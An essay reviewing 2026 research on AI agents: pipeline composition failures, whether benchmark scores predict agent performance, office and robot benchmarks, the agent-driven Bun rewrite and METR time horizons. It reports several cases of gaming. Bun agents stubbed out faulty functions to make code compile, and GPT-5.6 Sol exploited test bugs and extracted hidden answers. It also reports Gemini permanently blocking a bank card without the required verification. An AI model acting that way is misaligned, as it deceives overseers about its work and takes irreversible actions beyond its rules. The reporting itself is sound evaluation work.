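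Across six whole-pipeline runs by Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming harness, nearly half of the files submitted for keypoint tracking and walking classification were in the wrong format and couldn't be graded. The agents made no such errors when they did each stage alone with the same formatting instructions.

They also chose simpler methods. Claude Code trained its keypoint software for fewer rounds. Codex left out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), which it had used in every separate keypoint test. Both left out some of the measurements over time that every agent had used when tested on walking classification alone.

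Knowing how to divide up the job did not help the agents much. In runs where they got only the raw data and the scientific goal, they merged several stages or replaced them with cruder ones, but their final scores were about the same as with all seven sets of instructions. Across all 12 whole-pipeline runs, they found a significant effect of the light in only one of 48 cases.

### What the gold inputs isolate

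Horstmann and colleagues inserted the gold inputs into pipelines that the agents had already written. The software stayed the same, so any improvement came from the inputs. The table gives the average score for the final stage (1.00 is a pass) and the number of passes.

| Inputs to the final stage | Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | Codex with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own results | 0.47 (0 of 3) | 0.30 (0 of 3) |
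| Gold body tracking, the rest its own | 0.53 (0 of 3) | 0.33 (0 of 3) |
| All gold inputs | 0.93 (2 of 3) | 0.83 (1 of 3) |
| Final stage written and tested alone | 1.00 (3 of 3) | 0.73 (1 of 3) |

The final stage still failed every time with gold body tracking, so tracking errors were not the only obstacle. They may still have contributed to the failures, because fixing one of several broken stages may not change the final result.

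Giving the final stage gold inputs from every earlier stage tests only the final stage's own software. With these inputs, Opus 4.6 passed two of three trials. Its score had fallen from 1.00 when the stage was tested alone to 0.47 in the pipeline, and the gold inputs recovered about seven-eighths of that loss. The rest may come from weaker software written during the long task, but with only three trials it could also be chance. For GPT-5.4, the gold inputs recovered all of its loss.

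The experiment does not show which of the middle stages caused the problem. Finding out would require replacing them one at a time, and also in pairs, in case two broken stages hide each other's effects.

### A compliance check that repeats the mistake

A second gold-input experiment, in Bek, Bok and Sun's *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026), had a much clearer result. It gave GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, a nine-stage investment job. The model had to read a client's mandate, which sets limits such as the largest allowed holding, then research companies, build a portfolio and check it. All 33 portfolios met the mandate when every stage got correct inputs, but none of 33 did when the agent worked from its own earlier outputs.

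The portfolios were close to the ideal one, scoring 0.934 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. However, the agent recorded the mandate in a plausible but nonstandard form. The software that built the portfolio could not find several of the limits in that record and dropped them without warning. The monitoring stage then compared the portfolio with the same incomplete record and approved it.

Four stages in a row, from monitoring to repairing the portfolio, got perfect scores for handling the inputs they received. A check against the client's original mandate would have caught the error. Starliner's emulator had a similar weakness, since it lacked the same thruster map as the software it was supposed to test.

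All 33 runs used the same model and mandate, so they are closer to one repeated case than to 33 separate ones. The portfolio software also could not express two of the limits, which may have made some failures unavoidable. The experiment shows how a workflow made of good stages can fail completely, but not how often this happens.

### Reasoning and movement in one task

Measuring a composition gap requires parts that work at least some of the time. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such parts with 30 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. Ten tasks mainly require remembering and reasoning, such as matching cards seen earlier. Ten require precise or well-timed movement, such as taking an item from a conveyor belt. The other ten combine both, such as adding ingredients in a remembered order and then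 turning down the stove at the right temperature.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine systems tested. It succeeded in 52.7% of attempts at the reasoning tasks and 39.0% at the movement tasks, which gives a product estimate of 20.5%. It completed 12.0% of attempts at the combined tasks, so the composition gap is about −8.5 percentage points. Splitting the results by difficulty shows where the gap arises. Each observed rate in the first three rows comes from 100 attempts.

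| Difficulty | Reasoning | Movement | Product estimate | Combined tasks | Composition gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64% | 44% | 28% | 26% | −2 |
| Medium | 50% | 39% | 20% | 7% | −13 |
| Hard | 44% | 34% | 15% | 3% | −12 |
| All | 52.7% | 39.0% | 20.5% | 12.0% | −8.5 |

Multiplying the success rates for reasoning and movement predicts success on the combined tasks well for the easy tasks and badly for the others. One likely reason is that harder versions of the combined tasks add more operations, such as extra meal orders, each of which can fail. The estimate assumes that a combined task needs one reasoning success and one movement success. If a typical task needs two movement successes, the estimate becomes 52.7% × 39.0% × 39.0%, or 8.0%, which is below the observed 12.0%.

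Huang and colleagues also found that most combined runs failed early. GPT-6 Astra averaged 13.3 out of 100 for partial progress on these tasks, barely above its 12.0% success rate. The partial score would have been much higher if the model had usually failed near the end.

For three of the systems, they also classified the first unrecovered error in each failed run across all 30 tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, 55% of these errors were in movement, most often a failed or lost grasp. Only 6% to 11% of each system's failures came from errors in using the result of one action to choose the next. That share may be higher in the combined tasks alone, but the −8.5-point difference is still weak evidence of a separate problem with composition.

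The average also depends heavily on one task, assembling meals from a conveyor belt, which accounted for 18 of GPT-6 Astra's 36 successes on the combined tasks. Without it, the success rate would be 6.7%. The agent never completed five of the other nine tasks.

Some of the other systems had positive gaps, including six robot models that Huang and colleagues had trained on demonstrations of the tasks. One of these, π0.5, succeeded in 3.5% of reasoning attempts and 12.0% of movement attempts. This gives a product estimate of 0.4%, but π0.5 completed 3.6% of the combined attempts. Most of its successes came from weighing produce and assembling meals, usually in easy versions with a single item or order, which require little memory.

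GPT-6 Astra's movement score would also be lower on a real robot, even with movement tested on its own, because the simulator paused while the model was thinking. The model averaged about nine seconds per decision on the movement tasks, but the hardest version of one task allows only 2.6 seconds to press a button after a light comes on.

Huang and colleagues plan gold-input tests that supply the correct memory in some runs and ready-made movements in others. Any shortfall that remained with both kinds of help would be much better evidence of a composition problem.

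### When one skill leaves the robot out of position

Tests of short robot skills show more directly how one stage can cause problems for the next. *Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested such skills in simulated homes. It first tested skills such as walking to an object, picking it up and opening a door separately, starting each test from a moment in a successful human demonstration, with the robot and objects well placed. An agent then called the same skills one after another to do complete chores, so each skill started wherever the last had left the robot.

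| Skill tested alone | Successes |
|---|---|
| Move to an object | 27 of 35 |
| Pick up an object | 28 of 29 |
| Put an object in a container | 11 of 13 |
| Put an object on a surface | 6 of 6 |
| Open a door | 7 of 7 |
| Close a door | 4 of 6 |
| Turn on a switch | 7 of 8 |

Overall, the skills succeeded in 87% of the separate tests. In one round of ten chores, only 43% of attempts at a skill succeeded, and the robot finished one chore, turning on a radio. The two percentages are only roughly comparable, because the chores used a different mix of skills and the agent often retried a skill that was stuck.

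The ten chores required between four and 26 steps each. If every step had an independent 87% chance of success, with no retries, the robot would have finished about two chores. It finished one, which is not clearly worse. The shortfall is clearer in the share of steps completed. On the same assumption, the robot should have completed about 45% of the steps before its first failure, but over three rounds it completed only 19.5%, even though the agent could retry.

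Part of the shortfall arises because one skill can leave the robot in a bad position to start the next. A robot can reach the right area and have the object in view, but still be too far away to pick it up. Opening a door can move the next object out of sight. In both cases the first skill has achieved its own goal, so testing it alone would not reveal the problem. CHIMP's fall in the doorway at the DARPA Robotics Challenge had a related cause.

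Rui and colleagues tried a stricter check after each walk. The agent now required the object to be within arm's reach, whereas before it had only required the robot to be in the right area. In the same ten chores, the number of walks rose from 74 to 99, and the robot completed the radio task, which it had failed under the looser check. The robot still failed the other nine, and one extra success could be luck.

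In the 130 failed attempts with the stricter check, the robot stopped too far away in 35, and the object was out of view or the wrong one in 37. In the other 58, the largest group, the robot failed to grasp, press or place something it had already reached. A better check can't fix those failures. They probably require training that starts from the awkward positions left by earlier skills, as well as from clean demonstrations.

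### What subtask scores from office work mean

Many benchmarks give partial credit for subtasks completed during a full run, whereas component scores come from testing each stage on its own. High partial credit alongside a low full-task score may only reflect that the full task requires every subtask to succeed, so the chances of success multiply.

*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 135 hospital office tasks, such as asking an insurer to approve a treatment or appealing a refused claim. The agents worked in simulated patient records, insurers' websites and a fax program. Tasks have 12.6 subtasks on average, and a task counts as complete only if the agent passes all of them.

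Claude Opus 4.6 completed 36.3% of full tasks, the highest rate of any agent, while GPT-5.4 had the highest rate on subtasks, passing 82.8%. Nigam Shah, one of the researchers, called this gap surprising in Stanford Medicine's *The $1 Trillion Problem AI Still Can't Yet Solve* (2026). GPT-5.4's own gap is larger, because it completed only 26.7% of full tasks.

Working backward from the formula for the product estimate gives the number of independent steps that would produce both of an agent's scores:

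n = ln(P) / ln(p)

Here P is the share of full tasks completed and p is the share of subtasks passed. For GPT-5.4, n = ln(0.267) / ln(0.828), or about 7. The same calculation works for SaaS-Bench, the business software test in which the misdated bill occurred. Shi and colleagues gave 14 models 106 tasks, graded at checkpoints with different weights. The models that did the full set earned 23% to 44% of the checkpoint credit, but no model completed more than 3.8% of the tasks.

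| Agent and benchmark | Subtask or checkpoint score | Full tasks completed | Independent steps implied | Actual number per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 on HealthAdminBench | 82.8% | 26.7% | 7 | 12.6 on average |
| Claude Opus 4.7 on SaaS-Bench | 43.9% | 3.8% | 4 | typically 10 to 20 |

Both agents completed more tasks than they would have if each step succeeded or failed independently. With 12.6 independent subtasks per task, GPT-5.4 would have completed about 9% of the hospital tasks instead of 26.7%. Its failures were concentrated in some of the tasks, and it failed about three subtasks in each task it did not complete. On SaaS-Bench, ten independent checkpoints, each with a 43.9% chance of being passed, would give a success rate of roughly 1 in 4,000, but Opus 4.7 completed four of 106 tasks.

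Shi and colleagues call near-zero completion a mathematical inevitability because the success rates at each checkpoint multiply. They are right that completion rates fall below checkpoint scores, but their own results show that the checkpoints are far from independent. Some tasks are easier than others, and one mistake can fail several checkpoints at once, as when an agent attached all of a company's invoices to the wrong type of customer. Multiplying the checkpoint scores would therefore greatly underestimate how often agents complete full tasks.

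Agents also failed more often later in a task. Every model that Shi and colleagues analyzed passed fewer late checkpoints than early ones. On HealthAdminBench, agents often failed to write down details they would need later, even though they had a place for notes. They also avoided downloading and uploading files, and rarely went back for information they had missed. A person could return to the patient's record, but the agents often ran out of steps before doing so.

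### Older models and better harnesses

Companies have since replaced most of the language models in these studies.

| Study | Main models tested | Replaced by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Horstmann and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | both |
| Bek and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | yes |
| Huang and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra, Gemini-4-Argon, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
| Rui and colleagues | robot skills built on π0.5, checked by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
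| Bedi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.5 | all five |
| Shi and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and 12 others | both of those named |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, an upgrade to Opus 4.8, in July 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in November. The scores in the older studies are therefore poor estimates of what agents can do now.

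A newer model does not always score higher, though. Steel.dev's *HealthAdminBench*, a leaderboard page last updated in June 2026, lists results from Anthropic's own version of the hospital test. Claude Mythos 5 and the earlier Opus 4.8 both completed 51.9% of the tasks. Anthropic ran each model only once, so the test could have missed a small difference between them.

Changing the harness or the model's input had a much larger effect. Opus 4.6 completed 14.8% of the hospital tasks when it worked from screenshots in the researchers' standard harness. It completed 36.3% in Anthropic's own harness, and 51.9% in the standard harness when it was given a labeled list of each page's buttons and fields. Real hospital and insurance websites rarely provide such clean labels, so 51.9% probably overstates what the agent could do on them.

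Steel.dev reports that agents in the standard harness completed more than 90% of tasks when given step-by-step instructions written for each one. The agents could evidently carry out nearly all the steps once someone had worked them out. These instructions act as a gold input for planning, and a hospital that had to write them for every case would save little work.

Training may give an agent some of that knowledge permanently. Bedi and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5, a model anyone can download, on examples from 100 of the tasks. It then completed 14 of the other 35 tasks (40%), up from six (about 17%) before training. Those 35 tasks used the same simulated websites as the training examples, so an agent trained this way could do worse when an insurer redesigns its site.

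## Do general benchmark scores predict how well a model works as an agent?

Testing an agent on the stages of a particular job takes time and money, so most people who choose AI models or forecast their progress have only general benchmark scores, on tests such as science exams, math problems and short programming exercises. A model that scores much higher than another on these tests will usually be the better agent too. The scores are much less reliable for comparing models of similar strength, and they do not predict well whether an agent will finish a given job.

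### Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others

Epoch AI, a research group, compared how 17 benchmarks rank the same models. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, with 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and still 0.68 for different types. Epoch AI points out that some of this agreement is easy to achieve, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

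Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that a single "general capability" dimension accounts for about half the variation in scores. A second, much weaker dimension separates models good at agent tasks from those good at vision and advanced math. The five models at the agent end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the title. This dimension was only borderline significant, but it suggests that a model can be a better agent than you would expect from its other scores.

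### Predicting agent scores from 100 questions

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tried to replace agent benchmarks, which can cost thousands of dollars per model, with a short list of ordinary questions. They used 14 models and four agent benchmarks, three on software and one, GAIA, on research questions that require tools and web browsing. For each agent benchmark, they searched about 60,000 questions from 19 other benchmarks for the 100 whose results best matched the models' agent scores. They then fitted a formula that predicts a model's agent score from its results on those questions.

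With so many questions and so few models, some questions will match the agent scores by luck. Song and colleagues therefore used *held-out prediction*. They left one model out, chose the questions and fitted the formula on the other 13, and predicted the missing model's score. They repeated this for each model.

This precaution matters because a method can be much less accurate for models that weren't used to fit it. On GAIA, a standard statistical method called the lasso had an average error of 0.02 percentage points for the models used to fit it, but 8.6 points for models left out. PACE's error rose only from 4.6 to 5.8 points. The table shows PACE's results for left-out models.

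| Agent benchmark | Job | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Answer research questions | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported bugs | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fix bugs from reports with images | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | Write tests that expose a bug | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

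This is good accuracy for less than 1% of the cost, though the errors are small partly because the models have similar scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the lasso ranked the models very poorly (0.15), yet its average error was only 2.8 points.

The left-out models were also partly familiar, since 11 of the 14 had at least one relative from the same developer in the group. For example, when Song and colleagues left out Claude Opus 4.6, the group still included Opus 4.5. They warn that errors may be larger for models with a different design or training method.

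PACE was not tested on unfamiliar jobs. Each agent benchmark needs its own 100 questions, and choosing them requires agent scores from other models. A company with a new kind of job would first have to run about a dozen models on that job.

The chosen questions also don't have to test abilities the job requires. SWE-bench Verified involves only text, but 63 of the 100 questions used to predict its scores came from tests of visual puzzles and web page images. Song and colleagues explain that these questions best separated the strongest models, while most models could already answer the programming questions. Training a model on visual puzzles might therefore raise its predicted score without making it better at fixing bugs.

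### Matching a model's abilities to a question's demands

In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) predicted models' success on individual questions. They had GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of natural science. Ratings run from 0, which means the question doesn't require the ability at all, to "5 or more". On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with those of a panel of five people.

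They placed 15 models on the same scales. A model's ability is roughly the level at which it answers half the questions correctly. One small DeepSeek model scored 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K, a set of school math problems, require levels of 2 and 1 respectively, and the model answered 90.5% of them correctly. On the hard version of OlymMATH, where some ratings reach 4 or 5, it answered 13.3% of the questions correctly.

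Zhou and colleagues then trained a program for each model to predict from the ratings which questions the model would get right. They measured accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The average was 0.84 on familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of the training and 0.75 on benchmarks left out entirely.

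These results are strong for unseen questions but not for unseen models, because each program learned from one model's answers. A new model has to answer a large set of questions before anyone can predict the rest.

The questions also did not require the models to act as agents. In a 2025 preprint with the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that few of their benchmarks test agent-like functions. The scale that comes closest to measuring the length of a job is "volume", on which ten easy additions score higher than one. But in an agent's work, unlike in a set of separate additions, a mistake in one step can spoil the next. The ADeLe Team, which develops the scales, has called for new versions because much stronger models and agents have appeared since the first version.

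### Fifteen models in a simulated bank

In *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly compared models' general scores with their behavior as agents. They used 1,451 conversations in which 15 models handled customer service for a simulated bank under its rules on identity checks and permissions. Each model also had seven general scores, covering abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and judging whether its own answers are correct.

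AI graders read the conversations and scored seven kinds of behavior: understanding the goal, keeping track of the situation, planning, choosing actions, monitoring progress, recovering from errors and knowing when to stop. Guo and colleagues then predicted each model's average task score from the general scores, the behavior scores or both.

They held out whole families of models. To predict the scores of the three Claude models, for example, they fitted the formula only on models from the other seven developers. This is a harder test than PACE's, because none of the models used to fit the formula are closely related to the ones being predicted.

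| Information used | Rank correlation | Average error (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Average task score of the other families | none | 8.5 |
| General scores | 0.42 | 6.9 |
| Behavior scores | 0.69 | 4.8 |
| General and behavior scores | 0.78 | 4.6 |

Using general scores to predict agent performance reduced the error by less than a fifth compared with guessing the average. If scores follow a bell curve, a predictor with a rank correlation of 0.42 picks the better of two models about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and one with a correlation of 0.78 does so about 79% of the time.

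General scores can be badly misleading. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 5 on all seven general scores but lost to it on all seven kinds of behavior. The table shows three of each.

| Score (out of 100) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| General: knowledge | 91.0 | 87.5 |
| General: reasoning | 70.6 | 66.2 |
| General: judging its own answers | 80.4 | 68.3 |
| Behavior: choosing actions | 39.7 | 58.4 |
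| Behavior: recovering from errors | 40.7 | 58.3 |
| Behavior: knowing when to stop | 31.8 | 48.2 |

Guo and colleagues' formula used the general scores to predict an overall behavior score of 68.5 for Gemini and 64.2 for Sonnet 5, but the actual scores were 54.8 and 69.7. All three Claude models scored 5 to 8 points higher than predicted, which is consistent with the pattern Epoch AI calls "Claudiness".

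Gemini's poor result was due at least partly to repeatable errors. Guo and colleagues restarted three models several times from the same points in earlier conversations. In one conversation, a customer had reported a stolen card, and Gemini permanently blocked the card without the required verification in every repetition. Claude Fable 5 and a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, never did. Gemini broke a rule at least once in six of the 18 tasks tested this way, GLM-5.2 in three and Fable 5 in one. Guo and colleagues had already looked at some of these cases, so the counts are not typical error rates.

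### Recovery and stopping are hard to predict

General benchmark scores were least useful for predicting how well models recover and know when to stop. For choosing actions, predictions based on these scores had 44% less squared error than guessing the average, but the reduction was only 18% for recovery and 15% for stopping. This is a serious weakness because whole-task success depends heavily on recovery.

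Some of the difficulty may come from noisy measurement. Graders could score recovery only when an agent had made a mistake and had a chance to fix it. When Guo and colleagues split the tasks into two sets, how well a model recovered relative to its prediction in one set was almost unrelated to how it did in the other (a rank correlation of 0.01). For stopping, the correlation was 0.65, so noise is a weaker explanation there.

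### How far to trust the bank study

The largest problem is that the behavior scores and the task scores came from the same conversations. If an agent raises the withdrawal limit on the wrong account, it gets a low score for choosing actions and probably fails the task too. The graders didn't see the task scores or the models' names, but they saw the mistake. The correlation of 0.78 therefore partly reflects mistakes that lowered both scores, and a forecaster could not have had the behavior scores before the agent ran.

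A fairer test would score behavior on some tasks and use those scores to predict results on others. Behavior would probably still have some predictive value, because models that behaved better than predicted on one set of tasks tended to do so on the other (rank correlation 0.80).

Fifteen models is also a small sample. Using general scores cut the average error in predicting overall behavior from 5.9 to 4.5 points, but about half of that improvement came from one weak model, MiniMax M3. Guo and colleagues also chose a setting in their formula after seeing how different values performed on all 15 models. When they chose it using only the models in each training group, the error in predicting task scores rose from 6.9 to 7.8 points for general scores and from 4.6 to 6.1 for general and behavior scores combined. The error for behavior scores alone stayed at 4.8. It is therefore fairly safe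 to say that behavior scores predict task scores better than general scores do, at least for these tasks, but adding general scores to behavior scores may not help.

Customer service at a bank also depends heavily on following rules. General scores might predict performance better in jobs where the main difficulty is knowledge or reasoning.

### Ranking models, predicting an average and predicting one job

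The rank correlations of 0.81 from Song and colleagues' PACE and 0.42 from Guo and colleagues may be compatible. Song and colleagues picked the best questions for each benchmark and usually had a related model to learn from. Guo and colleagues used the same seven scores for every benchmark and held out whole model families. The tasks also differed, and nobody has varied these conditions one at a time.

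Ranking models is the easiest of these problems, because predicted scores can be several points off and still put the models in the right order. PACE put about one pair in six in the wrong order. Most of these pairs were probably models of similar strength, which are the hardest for a buyer to choose between.

The ranking of models can also change with how an agent sees and controls the computer. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,910 short tasks with parts of web pages, such as date pickers and sliders. With a screenshot and a text list of the page's elements, GPT-5 mini passed 83.1% of the tasks and the newer GPT-5.4 passed 81.5%. With only the screenshot, GPT-5 mini fell to 48.9% while GPT-5.4 rose to 83.8%, so no single ranking of the two models can be right in both cases. PACE avoided this problem by using one harness for every model.

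Predicting an agent's average score requires more than ranking models correctly, and even the average does not determine which jobs will succeed. An agent that averages 60% might complete the same six jobs in ten every time and always fail the other four, or it might have a 60% chance of completing each job.

To predict one job, a forecaster also needs to know how hard it is. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, estimate the chance that an agent completes a programming task with this formula:

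P = 1 / (1 + e^−(m + h − d))

Here m is the model's ability, h is the harness's contribution and d is the task's difficulty. If m + h equals d, the agent has a 50% chance of success. If m + h exceeds d by 2, the chance is 88%. Ge and colleagues can estimate d for a new task from its description, the existing code and a correct solution, and can predict how new pairings of known models and harnesses will perform. But their method doesn't work for a new model or harness. It also assumes that a harness helps every model equally, which may not always hold, given how differently losing the text list affected GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4.

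Task difficulty is hard to estimate in advance. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) estimated it for 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks, using the task descriptions and signs of a language model's uncertainty about them. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with actual difficulty when they could learn from other tasks in the same benchmark, and 0.23 when the benchmark was new. On the same bell-curve assumption as before, a correlation of 0.23 means they would pick the harder of two tasks only about 58% of the time.

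They also show that AUROC can be high despite this weakness. When they assigned the same difficulty to every task, the AUROC across all agents was still 0.72, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by making predictions for one model at a time, but some of their accuracy could still come from distinguishing easy benchmarks from hard ones.

A company that wants an agent to process expense claims could therefore use general scores to rule out clearly weaker models. To choose among the rest, it would have to test them on a sample of its own claims, in the harness it plans to use.

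## Software agents: from passing tests to finished programs

The integration lag was much shorter in programming than in driving, where 13 years passed between DARPA's Urban Challenge and a public driverless taxi. In 2021, language models could write some short functions but failed at most. Five years later, AI agents supervised by one engineer translated a program of more than half a million lines in 11 days.

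| Date | Job | Result | What people still did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (history) | Write one short function (HumanEval) | 28.8% on the first try | Designed the program and described each function |
| October 2023 (history) | Fix a reported bug (SWE-bench) | 2% | Found and described the bug, prepared the tests |
| August 2025 | The same job, on a checked set of bugs | about 75% | The same |
| May 2026 | Translate Bun into another language | All tests passed after 11 days | Planned, supervised and decided to merge |

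### From single functions to bug reports

HumanEval, which OpenAI published in 2021, has 164 short programming problems. It is a pure component test because someone has already decided what each function should do and written tests for it.

*SWE-bench*, released in 2023, is closer to a programmer's real job. It uses bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the project's code so that certain failing tests pass, without breaking tests that already passed. Both sets of tests come from the project developers' own change. At first, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved about 2% of the tasks, using files that a search tool had picked out for it.

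Most later scores are not strictly comparable with that 2% because they are for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people checked for fairness. The best models resolved 40% to 52% of these tasks in early 2025, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put the best score at about 64% that spring and 75% in August. Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

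OpenAI found that tests written for one particular change can be too strict, because they check for that change rather than for any correct solution. Scores near the top of the scale therefore partly measure flaws in the tests. OpenAI now recommends a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro.

SWE-bench also leaves out much of a software developer's job. Someone else has already noticed and clearly described each problem, and the fixes are small. In the part of the benchmark that METR studied, the developers' own solutions changed about 17 lines on average.

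### A large program rewritten in 2026

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), he estimates that the move would have taken a small team a full year. Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5, a product of his employer, Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025.

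The work went through four stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files.
2. Up to 64 agents translated the rest. For each file, one agent wrote the code and two others, which could not see the first one's reasoning, looked for mistakes.
3. The result did not compile. The compiler listed about 16,000 errors, and the agents worked through them.
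4. The agents then fixed failing tests. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and on 14 May every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

In the third stage, the compiler reported about one error for every 33 lines of the original program. A 97% success rate per line would give a program of 535,496 lines essentially no chance of working without repairs. The rewrite succeeded because the agents could repair the errors that the compiler and tests found.

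Some problems arose only when the agents worked together. Within two minutes of starting the full translation, agents sharing files ran commands that put aside or erased each other's changes. Later, when told to get the code to compile, agents replaced the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner fixed both problems by changing the agents' instructions, not the code. He spent most of the 11 days reading their output and adjusting the process in this way.

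Unlike the author of a new program, Sumner also had an old version of Bun that specified exactly what the new one had to do, and a test suite with about a million checks that worked on both versions. In effect, the agents had gold inputs for the design. The rewrite therefore shows that agents can build a very large program from a complete specification, but it provides much less evidence about whether they can work out what to build.

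Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June, and barely anyone noticed, according to Willison (2026). At Anthropic's public prices, the work before the merge would have cost about $165,000.

### How METR measures time horizons

Most programming jobs have no million-check test suite, so the Bun rewrite says little about what agents can usually do. METR tries to measure this with a *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

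1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. An agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes, which makes k about 0.8. The last column of the table shows what would happen if every minute of work carried the same independent risk of a fatal error, as the product estimate assumes.

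| Task length | Success on GPT-5's curve | Success with the same risk every minute |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |

GPT-5 did better on long tasks and worse on short ones than the product estimate implies, probably because its failures were concentrated in particular tasks. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

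A model with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily do everything an employee does in two hours. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear criteria for success, and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The human times are for people new to the project, so a programmer who knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

### METR's November 2026 update

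In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. That increase over 20 months would mean a doubling about every four months, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

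The doubling time gives a rough idea of how much the lag depends on the required reliability. Suppose a model succeeds half the time on tasks of a given length. If later models have success curves of the same shape as GPT-5's, the horizon has to grow about 5.5-fold before they succeed on those tasks 80% of the time, which would take about nine months at the current pace. Reaching 99% would require about 280-fold growth and take almost two and a half years. The 99% estimate is much less certain. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

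Models did worse on work that required judgment and could not be checked quickly. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

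The trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. In a March 2026 note, a METR researcher called the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty. At the time, METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours.

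Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Increasing AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Cheating can also distort the results. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited bugs in the tests more often than any public model METR had run in the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how such runs were treated (METR, 2026).

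### Agents on real work inside AI companies

OpenAI has tracked how its agents do on tasks from its own researchers. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking training runs, but failed 75% of the complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

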